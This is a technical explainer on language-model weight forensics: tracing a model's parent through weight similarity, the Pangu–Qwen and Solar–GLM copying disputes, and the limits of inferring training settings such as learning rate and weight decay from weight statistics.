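The Hacker News commenters had less information. Both models are mixtures of experts, but one commenter wrote that the 120-billion-parameter model was and the 20-billion-parameter one was not, a mistake that a later comment corrected. The larger model's files take up only about 65 gigabytes, and it runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Another commenter, asked how much memory it would need, estimated 120 gigabytes, or about one byte per weight. A third assumed it could run only in the cloud, but someone else pointed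 out that a 4-bit version would fit on a 96-gigabyte workstation card.

On 5 August, OpenAI published whatever outsiders had learned about the architecture from the leak four days earlier. Its model card also included facts that aren't in the weight and configuration files. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of computing time on NVIDIA H100 chips, and the smaller one took almost ten times less. The model's knowledge ends in June 2024. Before training, OpenAI used filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove some harmful text, especially about dangerous biology.

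## Can weights show which earlier model they came from?

Weights can show which earlier model they came from if the investigator also has that model's weights. Training starts from random weights, and two runs with different starting weights end with almost unrelated ones, even if both use the same data. Further training of a finished model changes its weights much less. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to confirm that Miqu's weights derive from those of Llama 2 70B, which the tensor shapes couldn't show.

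The random start leaves a lasting trace because rearranging a network's neurons doesn't affect its error. Training adjusts the weights to reduce that error, so nothing in training pushes the network from one arrangement towards another. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, show that with idealised optimisers the arrangement stays exactly as the random start set it. The common optimiser AdamW doesn't meet their conditions, because it scales each weight's adjustment separately. They still found strong traces in models trained with AdamW on trillions of further tokens.

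### Comparing weights number by number

The simplest test writes out two matrices as long lists of numbers, a and b, and computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² · √Σ b_i²)

The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows a made-up layer with three neurons, each with two weights.

| Model | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Cosine with the parent |
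|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (4, 1) | (−2, 3) | (1, −3) | 1 |
| Fine-tuned copy | (4.1, 0.8) | (−1.9, 3.2) | (1.2, −2.9) | 0.998 |
| Unrelated model | (1, −4) | (2, 1) | (−3, −1) | −0.03 |
| Fine-tuned copy, two neurons swapped | (−1.9, 3.2) | (4.1, 0.8) | (1.2, −2.9) | −0.01 |

With only six numbers, an unrelated model could easily score 0.4 by chance. In real matrices, a score that high is practically impossible for an unrelated model, because chance similarities shrink with the square root of the number of weights. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, they are typically around 0.0002.

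Real models give results much like those in the first three rows. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B with the 16-bit original and found a cosine of 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Fine-tuning can change the weights even less than this compression does. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, scored 0.9998 against its parent.

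The last row shows that reordering a model's neurons along with their connections leaves its output unchanged but makes the cosine no higher than an unrelated model's. Someone could therefore hide a model's origin from this test in minutes by reordering the neurons in every layer.

### Methods that survive reordering

Zhu and colleagues match each neuron in one model with its most similar neuron in the other. If one model descends from the other and nobody has reordered its neurons, each neuron matches the one in the same position. For unrelated models, the matching is a random shuffle, which almost never puts thousands of neurons close to their original order. The researchers can therefore calculate exactly how unlikely a given result would be without shared ancestry.

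Researchers tested 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, or 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers had trained it on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 originally.

Reordering the neurons defeats this version of the test, because the matching then looks random. Zhu and colleagues developed a second version that first aligns the neurons by their activations (their outputs for given inputs). This version requires running the models, but it also works for models of different sizes. They used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build two smaller models.

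HuRef, a method from 2024, avoids the problem by comparing products of matrices instead of single matrices. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef combines attention and feed-forward matrices into terms that don't change when someone rearranges the neurons.

The attention score between two tokens with vectors x and y shows why such terms exist:

q·k = (W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) y

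Reordering the numbers in the queries and keys in the same way leaves the product W_Qᵀ W_K unchanged, because the product is a sum with one term for each number in the query. Multiplying the product on both sides by the embeddings of some chosen tokens also removes the effect of reordering the hidden vector. HuRef condenses these products into a short vector and turns it into an image, so that people can compare models by eye. Zhu and colleagues found other changes that preserve a model's output but evade HuRef.

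Zhang and Goldstein start from the token embeddings. They take the tokens that both models share and calculate the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's. For an undisguised descendant, this rotation barely moves anything, and for a reordered one it is close to a pure reordering. The closeness to the best-fitting reordering is a number T, which reaches the hidden size d when the fit is perfect. The probability of such a fit by chance is at most about

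d! · exp(−T²/2)

where d! is the number of possible reorderings. For a hidden size of 4,096, the fit becomes significant once T exceeds about 245, only 6% of its maximum. This explains how a trace can survive trillions of tokens of further training.

On LeaFBench, a benchmark of related and unrelated models, this method classified every pair correctly, while HuRef reached 99.2%. Two methods that require running the models did worse, at 81.2% and 89.2%.

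### Comparing statistics layer by layer

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compute the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix. A model with 48 layers has four curves of 48 points, one each for its query, key, value and output matrices. To compare two models, they rescale the curves and compute their correlation, interpolating if one model has more layers. Like other statistics of whole tensors, these curves don't change when the weights within a matrix are reordered.

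This method reached 99.6% on LeaFBench, but it discards nearly all the information in the weights, leaving a few dozen points on a fairly smooth curve. Those are much easier to match by accident than millions of separate numbers. Yoon and colleagues report that most pairs of the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. They don't guarantee that the method works for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

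In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (August 2026) build spectral fingerprints from singular values, the strengths of a matrix's independent directions. For their "trace" score, they take the square root of the sum of the squared singular values for each layer, then correlate the resulting curves as Yoon and colleagues do. They tested 57 pairs of models and a noisy copy of each pair. The table gives the range of scores without noise, including those for AWM, a 2025 method that compares attention matrices after matching up the layers.

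| Relationship | Pairs | Trace | Yoon and colleagues | HuRef | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 27 | 0.03 to 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.96 | −0.10 to 0.38 | 0.000 to 0.008 |
| Same series, different size | 10 | 0.45 to 0.93 | 0.57 to 0.99 | Not applicable | 0.001 to 0.667 |
| Same base model | 20 | 0.997 to 1 | 0.997 to 1 | 0.996 to 1 | 0.997 to 1 |

All four methods separate models with the same base from the rest, but the 20 pairs with the same base are easy cases because none involves a long second round of pretraining. The trace score is better than the other methods at recognising models of the same series, such as Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It scored a same-series pair above an unrelated pair 85% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the standard deviations.

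Adding slight random noise to the weights left most trace scores almost unchanged, but it lowered the score for Mistral 7B and Mixtral, Mistral's mixture-of-experts model, from 0.868 to 0.426.

A second measure, meant for models with the same base, checks whether the strongest directions in two matrices still align. It fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as Chen and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B from 5,200 examples to 52,000. But compressing Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered it to 0.357, well below the 0.823 for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. A low score for a leaked 4-bit file could therefore be due to compression alone.

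The published scores for the first measure are also puzzling. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared weights. Because the weights in these matrices average about zero, the square root of this sum is proportional to their standard deviation. For attention matrices, the trace score should therefore agree almost exactly with Yoon and colleagues' method. The only real difference is that Chen and colleagues also include three feed-forward matrices.

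Yet for Mistral 7B and a DeepSeek model, the trace score is 0.17 and the other score is 0.93. The feed-forward matrices can't account for such gaps. The feed-forward curves of Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and the DeepSeek model would need average pairwise correlations of −0.84, −0.71 and −0.54. These add up to −2.09, but the correlations among three curves can't add up to less than −1.5. Chen and colleagues almost certainly calculated one of the two measures differently from its published formula.

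### Family trees and merged models

A pairwise test can show that two models are related without showing which came first. Suppose B and C are separate fine-tuned versions of A. Weight changes from different training runs are nearly at right angles, so if A is 3 units from B and 4 from C, then B and C are about 5 units apart. These distances place A between the other two, but they would be the same if A had been fine-tuned from B, and C from A. Identifying the original model requires other evidence, such as release dates.

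Horwitz and colleagues reconstructed such trees for large collections of models on Hugging Face, using distances between weights and assumptions about how model families are structured. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 60% of the models there had no documented parent. The method had trouble with merged models, which have several parents.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool modelDNA, released in July 2026, compares a model with 37 well-known base models without downloading the whole model. It uses the tensor positions in the safetensors header to read 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each sampled matrix. The location of each block depends only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the samples from any two models of the same shape come from the same places. For a model with seven billion parameters, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes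 in about two minutes.

The tool combines four signals (cosine similarities, standard-deviation curves, normalisation and bias vectors, and singular values) into a probability that one model descends from another. It reports a parent only at 0.90 or above. Between 0.50 and 0.90 it abstains, because Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed parent. If it can't compute one of the signals, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so that missing evidence doesn't raise the score.

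They tested it on 15 models whose developers had documented the parent, with eight candidate parents. It identified the right parent for all 13 models that counted towards the result and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. True parents scored at least 0.94, and wrong ones at most 0.66. With only 107 comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%.

They left the other two models out of the score because they expected the tool to fail on them. SOLAR-10.7B, an earlier model from the Korean company Upstage, has 48 layers, while its parent has 32. The tool reported no match because it can't yet line up models of different depths. The other model was a compressed copy in a format the tool can't unpack, so the tool gave no verdict. The tool also wrongly labeled Nous-Hermes a compressed copy of its parent, because fine-tuning had changed the weights so little.

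modelDNA can also estimate the proportions in a merged model. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents' weights, so the sampled numbers are nearly the same weighted average. If y is the merged model's sample and x_i are the parents' samples, then

y ≈ Σ_i α_i x_i, with Σ_i α_i = 1

The parents are usually fine-tuned from the same base model, so their weights are almost identical and a direct fit is unreliable. The tool therefore subtracts the base weights first. Suppose two weights are (10, 10) in the base, (10.2, 10) in parent A, (10, 10.1) in parent B and (10.14, 10.03) in the merged model. The differences from the base are (0.2, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0.14, 0.03), so the merged model is 70% A and 30% B. The tool uses half a million weights and finds the proportions that give the smallest squared error.

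Monarch-7B's creator had published mixing weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parent models, and the tool estimated them as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not classify the model as a merge. Two of the parents were very similar, and the merging method had added so much random variation that the three parents together didn't explain the model's weights sufficiently better than one parent alone.

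Leaving out a candidate can be more misleading. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and the tool gave Monarch-7B a share of 1.000 when it was on the list. When it was left out, one of AlphaMonarch-7B's grandparents got 0.44, which looks like a merging proportion but only reflects distant ancestry.

### Experts grown from a dense model

Upcycling turns an ordinary "dense" model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying its feed-forward block several times, adding a router and training further. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) reports that this beats training from scratch on the same budget when that budget is much smaller than the dense model's original one. In an experiment with a two-billion-parameter model and 100 billion further tokens, upcycling gave 1.1% lower error than continuing to train the dense model.

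Upcycling should leave a trace in the resulting model's own weights. The experts begin as copies, so neurons in the same position start out identical across experts. Training makes them diverge but doesn't reorder them. Clear similarity between neurons in the same position would therefore suggest that the experts had a common origin, whereas experts with separate random starts should have cosine similarities near zero. An investigator could check this without the weights of any candidate parent, but the check wouldn't identify the parent.

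The check can fail in both directions. A developer training from scratch might give every expert the same random initial weights, which would make them look upcycled. A developer who does upcycle might instead cut the parent's dense block into slices and give each expert a different one. Those experts wouldn't resemble each other, but each would resemble part of the parent.

The attention matrices provide a second check, because upcycling usually carries them over without duplicating them. Chen and colleagues report an AWM score of 0.667 for Mistral 7B and Mixtral, while no other same-series pair exceeds 0.085 and no unrelated pair reaches 0.01. They list the two models as members of the same series, but a score this high is strong evidence that the attention weights have a common origin.

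### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In late June 2025, Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper in which Yoon and colleagues claim that Huawei upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Reuters reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* that it couldn't reach the group or find out who was behind it.

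The claim rests mainly on an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models' standard-deviation curves. The average covers queries (0.867), keys (0.928), values (0.939) and attention outputs (0.973). Yoon and colleagues also found similar curves for the feed-forward matrices. As a check, they compared a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with the smaller dense model that Alibaba had openly upcycled it from, and the curves were still similar.

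Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It said its team had developed the architecture itself and trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Critics had pointed out that Huawei's code contained a copyright notice from the Qwen team. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports the lab's answer that it had followed open-source licences and kept the required notices. Some commentators objected that standard deviations were too crude to establish copying.

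The original repository soon disappeared, and sweetsky123 posted a copy, *LLM-Fingerprint*, with further comparisons. Pangu and Qwen both have biases in their query, key and value matrices, which is unusual in recent models, and the curves for these biases are also similar. The update concedes that one or two overlaps could be coincidence and that some other models also resemble each other in their value and output matrices. Pangu and Qwen score highest on those two matrices. The update also mentions messages from supposed Huawei insiders, but HonestAGI couldn't verify who had sent them.

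A correlation of 0.927 is unlikely to be a coincidence if we judge it by the trace score, whose highest value for an unrelated pair is 0.62. On Yoon and colleagues' measure, five of the 27 unrelated pairs in Chen and colleagues' tables score above 0.927, which would make the correlation almost worthless as evidence. But those scores don't fit the published formula, and the trace score follows it more closely.

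The similarity could still have a cause other than copied weights. Two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, have a trace score of 0.930, even though their developers trained them from separate random starts, using the same recipe and data. The copyright notice shows that Huawei's team had at least used Qwen's code. If the team also followed Qwen's design and training settings closely, similar curves could have appeared without any shared weights.

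The figures therefore don't prove the accusation. Direct evidence would require comparing individual neurons or matrices, as AWM and Zhang and Goldstein's method do. Both models are public, so anyone can make this comparison. A result like the one for Mixtral would strongly support HonestAGI, while a score below 0.01 would support Huawei. Pangu's different tokenizer wouldn't prevent the comparison, since AWM doesn't use the embeddings and Zhang and Goldstein's method needs only the tokens that both models share.

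### Upstage's Solar Open and GLM

On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived its model Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage was competing in a government programme that required teams to train their models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was that some of the two models' normalisation weights were 96.8% similar.

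Upstage held a public verification session the next day and disclosed its training records. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, called the similarity a statistical illusion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Upstage had reused some open-source code for running the model, and Digital Today reports that the company corrected the licence notice.

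Kim was right about the similarity. Normalisation weights are scaling factors that usually start at 1 and stay mostly positive, so lists of them point in roughly the same direction whatever their details. Take the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9). One rises where the other falls, yet their cosine is 0.987. If the weights in two unrelated models have mean m and vary around it with standard deviation s, the expected cosine is about

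m² / (m² + s²)

Variation of just 18% around the mean gives 0.968, the figure in the accusation. Ordinary weight matrices don't have this problem, because their positive and negative numbers largely cancel.

Subtracting each list's mean before computing the cosine fixes this and gives the ordinary correlation. Sionic AI did so in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and withdrew its original conclusion. It also tested INTELLECT-3, which was fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent Microsoft model.

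| Pair | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By the measure used in the accusation, Phi resembled GLM even more than Solar did. Solar's layers were also almost as similar to GLM layers with different numbers (average cosine 0.940) as to those with the same number (0.950). If Upstage had started from GLM's weights, the layers with the same number should have been noticeably more similar than the others.

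Sionic AI cautions that normalisation weights alone can't determine a model's ancestry, since they make up less than 0.0002% of Solar's parameters. A developer could also have reset them before training further. But the accusation was based entirely on these weights, and after the correction they don't support it. Upstage's training records are separate evidence that the company trained Solar from scratch.

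The same analysis weakens one of HonestAGI's additional arguments about Pangu. Sionic AI found that normalisation weights tend to grow from early layers to late ones in both Solar and GLM. Similar trends across layers can therefore appear in models that share no weights.

### Missing parents and distilled models

All these tests require a candidate parent, except the comparison of experts within one file. If a company trained a leaked model from an earlier one that it never released, outsiders have nothing to compare it with. A "no match" report from modelDNA rules out, at most, the models in its database. A match may not mean that one developer took another's finished model, because two training runs from the same random initial weights would also look related.

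Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, doesn't leave this kind of trace either. The student learns from the teacher's text but doesn't inherit its weights, so Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent. The tests can still identify the model the student started from. DeepSeek made one of its smaller models by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on text from its own R1 model, and Chen and colleagues found a trace score of 0.999 between that smaller model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise includes a distilled Qwen model among the relatives of Qwen2.5-7B.

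Looking for a model's teacher means running the model and studying its answers, but two models can give similar answers because they share training data, even if they have no weights in common. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and measured how much their most likely next tokens overlapped. Models trained on identical data from separate random starts had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their parents.

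## Can the optimiser, learning rate and other settings be recovered from the weights?

Researchers have recovered several training settings, including the optimiser, from the weights of small image-recognition networks. For a large language model, an investigator can at best estimate combinations of settings, such as the learning rate divided by the weight decay. Published measurements suggest that even this estimate can be wrong by a factor of more than 20.

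### Training a classifier to name the settings

In *Classifying the classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) trained 16,000 small image classifiers with randomly chosen settings. The networks had six to ten layers and between 20,000 and 390,000 weights. The researchers kept 20 snapshots of each network, 320,000 in all, then trained a second set of classifiers to predict a network's settings from its weights.

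In the first experiment, all the networks had the same architecture, with 92,868 weights each. The table shows which settings the researchers varied and which ones the best classifier recognised.

| Setting | Options | Recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Five public datasets | Yes |
| Optimiser | Adam, RMSProp, SGD with momentum | Yes |
| Activation function | ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh | Yes |
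| Initialisation (how the starting weights are chosen) | Constant, normal, two Glorot variants | Yes |
| Augmentation (random distortion of the images) | On, off | Yes |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 | No |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 to 0.005 | Not tested |

The researchers plot their classifiers' accuracies without giving the numbers, and describe them as fairly high for the settings the classifiers recognised. They didn't test the learning rate because it varied continuously and their classifiers choose between categories. The study therefore provides no evidence that weights reveal the learning rate.

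The best classifier was a deep network that took the raw weights as input. It had 10.9 million weights, over 100 times as many as each network it classified. A much simpler method predicted the dataset, optimiser and activation function nearly as well. It divides the weights into 30 groups, such as the biases of one layer, and computes 16 statistics for each group. Eight describe the weights themselves (mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles), and the rest describe the differences between neighbouring weights. A linear classifier then takes the resulting 480 numbers as input.

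The linear classifier relied on different weights for different settings. To predict the dataset, it mostly used the first-layer filters, which respond to edges in the images. For the optimiser it used the biases of the convolutional layers, and for the activation function it used the running averages stored by the normalisation layers. These two settings may be harder to recover from language models, since many have few biases and RMSNorm stores no running averages. However, in a preliminary experiment, deep classifiers did about as well after the researchers removed the biases and normalisation weights, so the other weights must contain similar information.

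A second experiment used networks with different architectures and gave the classifier only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network. The deep classifiers still did well compared with those given whole networks. They could partly infer the filter size of the convolutional layers from weights in the later, fully connected layers. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of weights given to the classifier, which ranged from 100 to 20,000. Classifiers based on simple statistics did much worse here, because the input no longer identified which layer the weights came from.

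Initialisation was the easiest setting to recognise from a small piece of the weights. Traces of it faded during training, fastest in the first and last layers, but remained clear at the end. However, the options differed much more than the starting distributions language model developers usually choose between. One option gave every weight the value 0.1, and another drew weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, the Glorot method gives a standard deviation of about 0.09.

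### From image classifiers to language models

A related problem is predicting a network's accuracy from its weights. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained 120,000 tiny image classifiers, each with 4,970 weights. For networks trained on greyscale photographs, a predictor that used seven statistics for each layer's weights and seven for its biases explained 98.4% of the variance in accuracy, and one that used only seven statistics for the whole network explained 91.4%. A predictor trained on these tiny networks could also rank much larger ones by accuracy fairly well, which suggests that some patterns carry over to other architectures.

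Unterthiner and colleagues also warn that two networks with the same settings but different random starts may be so similar that a predictor trained on one does well on the other just by matching it to the first. They avoided this by using each combination of settings only once. That would be hard to do with published language models, because most of them belong to a few families.

Later work replaced hand-picked statistics with representations that a neural network learns from the weights. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* tested one such representation, SANE, on nine collections of image classifiers, including one of vision transformers. SANE was best at predicting a network's final accuracy, but simple statistics were better at predicting accuracy five epochs ahead. The study cites earlier learned representations that could also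 predict hyperparameters, but it tested only predictions of accuracy.

In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the singular values of up to 499 language models to identify model families and estimate benchmark scores, but not to predict training settings. They found that post-training hardly changes the distribution of singular values. For example, the distributions for Llama 3.1 and a version post-trained by other developers were nearly identical. A hundred fine-tuned versions of one model would therefore count as roughly one example of pretraining settings, which would make the collection less useful for predicting training settings than its size suggests.

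An investigator could instead train a new collection of models. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared eleven optimisers by training 2,900 language models, the largest with 720 million parameters. This took about 30,000 GPU hours, or ten per model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million GPU hours, so 2,900 runs of that size would take about 6 billion. The investigator would therefore have to train the predictor on small models and hope that it still worked on one 160 times larger.

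Such a predictor would also have to be more accurate than an educated guess. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) lists the settings of seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All seven have a weight decay of 0.1, and six have a peak learning rate of 0.0003. An investigator who guessed these values without opening the files would often be right. Unusual settings would be the most interesting to recover, but the predictor would have the fewest examples of them to learn from.

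### How weight decay affects the size of the weights

Another approach needs no collection of networks. It starts from the optimiser's rule for changing the weights and calculates how large they should become. AdamW updates each weight w at every step as follows:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηa

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and a is a running average of the weight's recent gradients divided by their typical size. The first term shrinks the weight slightly and the second moves it by an amount that depends on the training data.

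Suppose that a has a typical size u and is unrelated to the current value of w. One step then changes the average of w² to

(1 − ηλ)²w² + η²u²

The weights stop growing when the shrinkage cancels the growth. Because ηλ is tiny, its square can be ignored, so this happens when 2ηλw² = η²u², or

w = u√(η/2λ)

The table gives some results for u = 1. The last column is 1/(ηλ), a rough measure of how long the weights take to settle.

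| Learning rate η | Weight decay λ | Settled size | Steps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | 0.0387 | 33,000 |
| 0.0006 | 0.2 | 0.0387 | 8,300 |
| 0.0003 | 0.2 | 0.0274 | 17,000 |

The first two runs end with weights of the same size, 0.0387. An investigator who measured that size could calculate that η/λ is 0.003 but couldn't tell which of the two runs had produced the weights.

The two runs would nevertheless have trained quite differently. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, explain that once the weights have settled, the size of each step relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ), which is twice as large in the second run as in the first. The settled network's rate of change therefore depends on the product of the two settings, while the size of its weights depends only on their ratio. Kosson and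 colleagues omit the factor of 2 from their formula for weight size, but this makes little difference in practice because u is unknown.

Even a correct ratio can mislead, because "weight decay" has two definitions. The original version of AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − λ at every step, whereas PyTorch's version multiplies them by 1 − ηλ. At a learning rate (η) of 0.0003, a weight decay (λ) of 0.1 in PyTorch is the same as 0.00003 in the original version. Some developers use no weight decay at all. According to Kosson and colleagues, the weights then keep growing and end up roughly proportional to the peak learning rate. The formula would still give a ratio for such a run, even though it used no weight decay.

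### Falling learning rates and short runs

The formula assumes a constant learning rate and enough steps for the weights to settle, neither of which can be taken for granted. At a constant rate, the gap between the squared size and its settled value shrinks in proportion to exp(−2ηλt), where t is the number of steps. Every Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.01. Even if the learning rate had stayed at its peak, only 58% of the gap would have closed for the 410-million-parameter model, whose peak rate was 0.0003, and 29% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

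Developers also usually lower the learning rate during training. Suppose the typical weight has settled at a size of 0.0387 with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, and the developer then cuts the learning rate to 0.00003. The weights would now settle at 0.0122, but ten times more slowly. After another 50,000 steps, the typical weight would still be 0.034. An investigator would calculate a ratio of learning rate to weight decay of 0.0023, when it was actually 0.003 before the cut and 0.0003 after it.

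Real schedules lower the learning rate gradually, so the target for the weights keeps changing, and the weights lag further behind it as the rate falls. In the published checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model, the typical size of the weights peaks about 30,000 steps into training and then declines.

### Weight sizes measured in language models

Ding fitted a Weibull distribution to the absolute values of the weights in each matrix of twelve open models. The distribution's scale parameter measures how large the weights typically are, and its shape parameter measures how their sizes are spread around that. In the feed-forward matrices, the shape was almost the same for every model, between 1.186 and 1.204. Randomly initialised weights have a shape of about 1.20, so the shape is almost useless for inferring the training settings.

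The scale varied much more. Its correlation with √(η/λ) was 0.94 across the five Pythia sizes that Ding measured. This is weaker support for the formula than it appears, because all five models had the same weight decay, so the comparison tests only the learning rate. The largest model also had the lowest learning rate. The formula predicts that the smallest model's weights should be 2.9 times as large as the largest model's, but the measured ratio was 1.5.

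The formula did much worse across families. The models in this table are all listed with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, so they should have the same scale.

| Model | Measured scale |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.0026 |
| OLMo 1 7B | 0.0032 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0097 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0138 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.0167 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.0171 |

The largest value is 6.6 times the smallest. Some of the listed settings may be wrong, especially for companies that disclose little about their training. The two OLMo models are a more reliable comparison because their developers published the training code, and their scales still differ by a factor of five. Inferring η/λ from the weights makes the error larger, because η/λ depends on the square of the weight size. Someone who calibrated the formula on OLMo 1 would overestimate the ratio for OLMo 2 by a factor of 27.

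Ding doesn't identify the cause, but mentions differences in initialisation, normalisation, training data and learning rate schedule.

The shape of the query and key matrices might contain some information about the product of the learning rate, weight decay and number of steps. In the Pythia models, the shape for the joined query, key and value matrices ranged from 1.05 to 1.18 and was generally lower when this product was higher. Model size also varied, so the cause is unclear. The type of attention seems to matter more. The query and key matrices had shapes between 0.76 and 0.99 in the OLMo models, which use ordinary attention, and between 1.10 and 1.16 in models with grouped-query attention.

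### Are the updates really unrelated to the weights?

The formula also assumes that the steps are unrelated to the weights. Ding tested this in a follow-up, *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026), by training a 70-million-parameter model with Pythia's architecture and recording every quantity in the update rule. Apart from negligible terms, one step changes the sum of the squared weights by

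−2η Σwa + η² Σa² − 2ηλ Σw²

The first term is zero if the steps are unrelated to the weights. The second is the growth that remains in that case, and the third is the shrinkage from weight decay. The next table shows each term's contribution to the total, ignoring signs.

| Step | Correlation with the weights | Size of the steps | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 93.1% | 4.7% | 2.2% |
| 5,000 | 88.7% | 4.3% | 7.0% |
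| 10,000 | 78.9% | 3.7% | 17.5% |
| 20,000 | 49.9% | 1.5% | 48.6% |

The term the derivation left out is by far the largest for most of the run. Ding interprets it as the learning signal. The result was nearly the same for four random starts and for a second architecture.

However, most of this correlation could come from Adam's averaging. Each step is an average of roughly the last ten gradients, so successive steps share most of their gradients. A weight is the sum of its past steps, so it tends to point the same way as the next step even if the gradients are pure noise. With Ding's averaging constant of 0.9, noise alone would make the first term 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 times as large as the second. The measured ratio is 20 to 21 up to step 10,000 and 33 at the end.

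The formula accounts for this overlap if u is the combined effect of overlapping steps. For pure noise, u is then 1. For this run, adding up the steps under Ding's actual learning rate schedule gives a typical weight of 0.086 after 20,000 steps, close to the 0.087 that Ding measured.

The same calculation fails for the published Pythia-70M, which has the same architecture, peak learning rate and weight decay. It gives a typical weight of about 0.16, but the actual value is 0.028. u would have to be less than 0.2 to match that value. An investigator cannot read u from a finished model, and these two runs alone suggest that it can vary by a factor of five or more.

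Ding suspects that the training data caused the difference between the two original runs. The Pythia developers used the Pile, a varied collection of text, while Ding used only Wikipedia articles. When Ding continued training the published model on those articles, its scale rose from 0.023 to 0.060. Batch size could also explain the difference. Ding's model processed about 12,000 tokens per step, while Pythia processed about 2.1 million (300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps).

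In *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (2026), Ding then continued training Pythia-70M on text shuffled to varying degrees. The better the previous token predicted the next one, the more the weights grew. According to the fitted formula for a learning rate of 0.0003, the squared scale grows 1.8 times as much on text that is one bit per token more predictable than fully shuffled text. Raising the learning rate to 0.0005 on fully shuffled text multiplies the growth by 2.5. Large weights could therefore be due to predictable data, a high learning rate or both.

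These runs lasted 8,000 steps, but the weights would have needed more than 300,000 steps to settle at that learning rate. The data may matter less in a longer run.

### Weights that never receive a gradient

The input embeddings of tokens missing from the training text give cleaner information, because a is always zero for them. If such a weight starts at w₀ and the learning rate at step t is η_t, then after the last step it is

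w = w₀(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)… ≈ w₀ exp(−λΣη_t)

This calculation doesn't depend on u, and it works for any learning rate schedule and any number of steps. It requires that the developer applied weight decay to the embeddings and that the investigator knows their starting size. For the unused tokens in gpt-oss, neither the use of weight decay nor the starting size is known.

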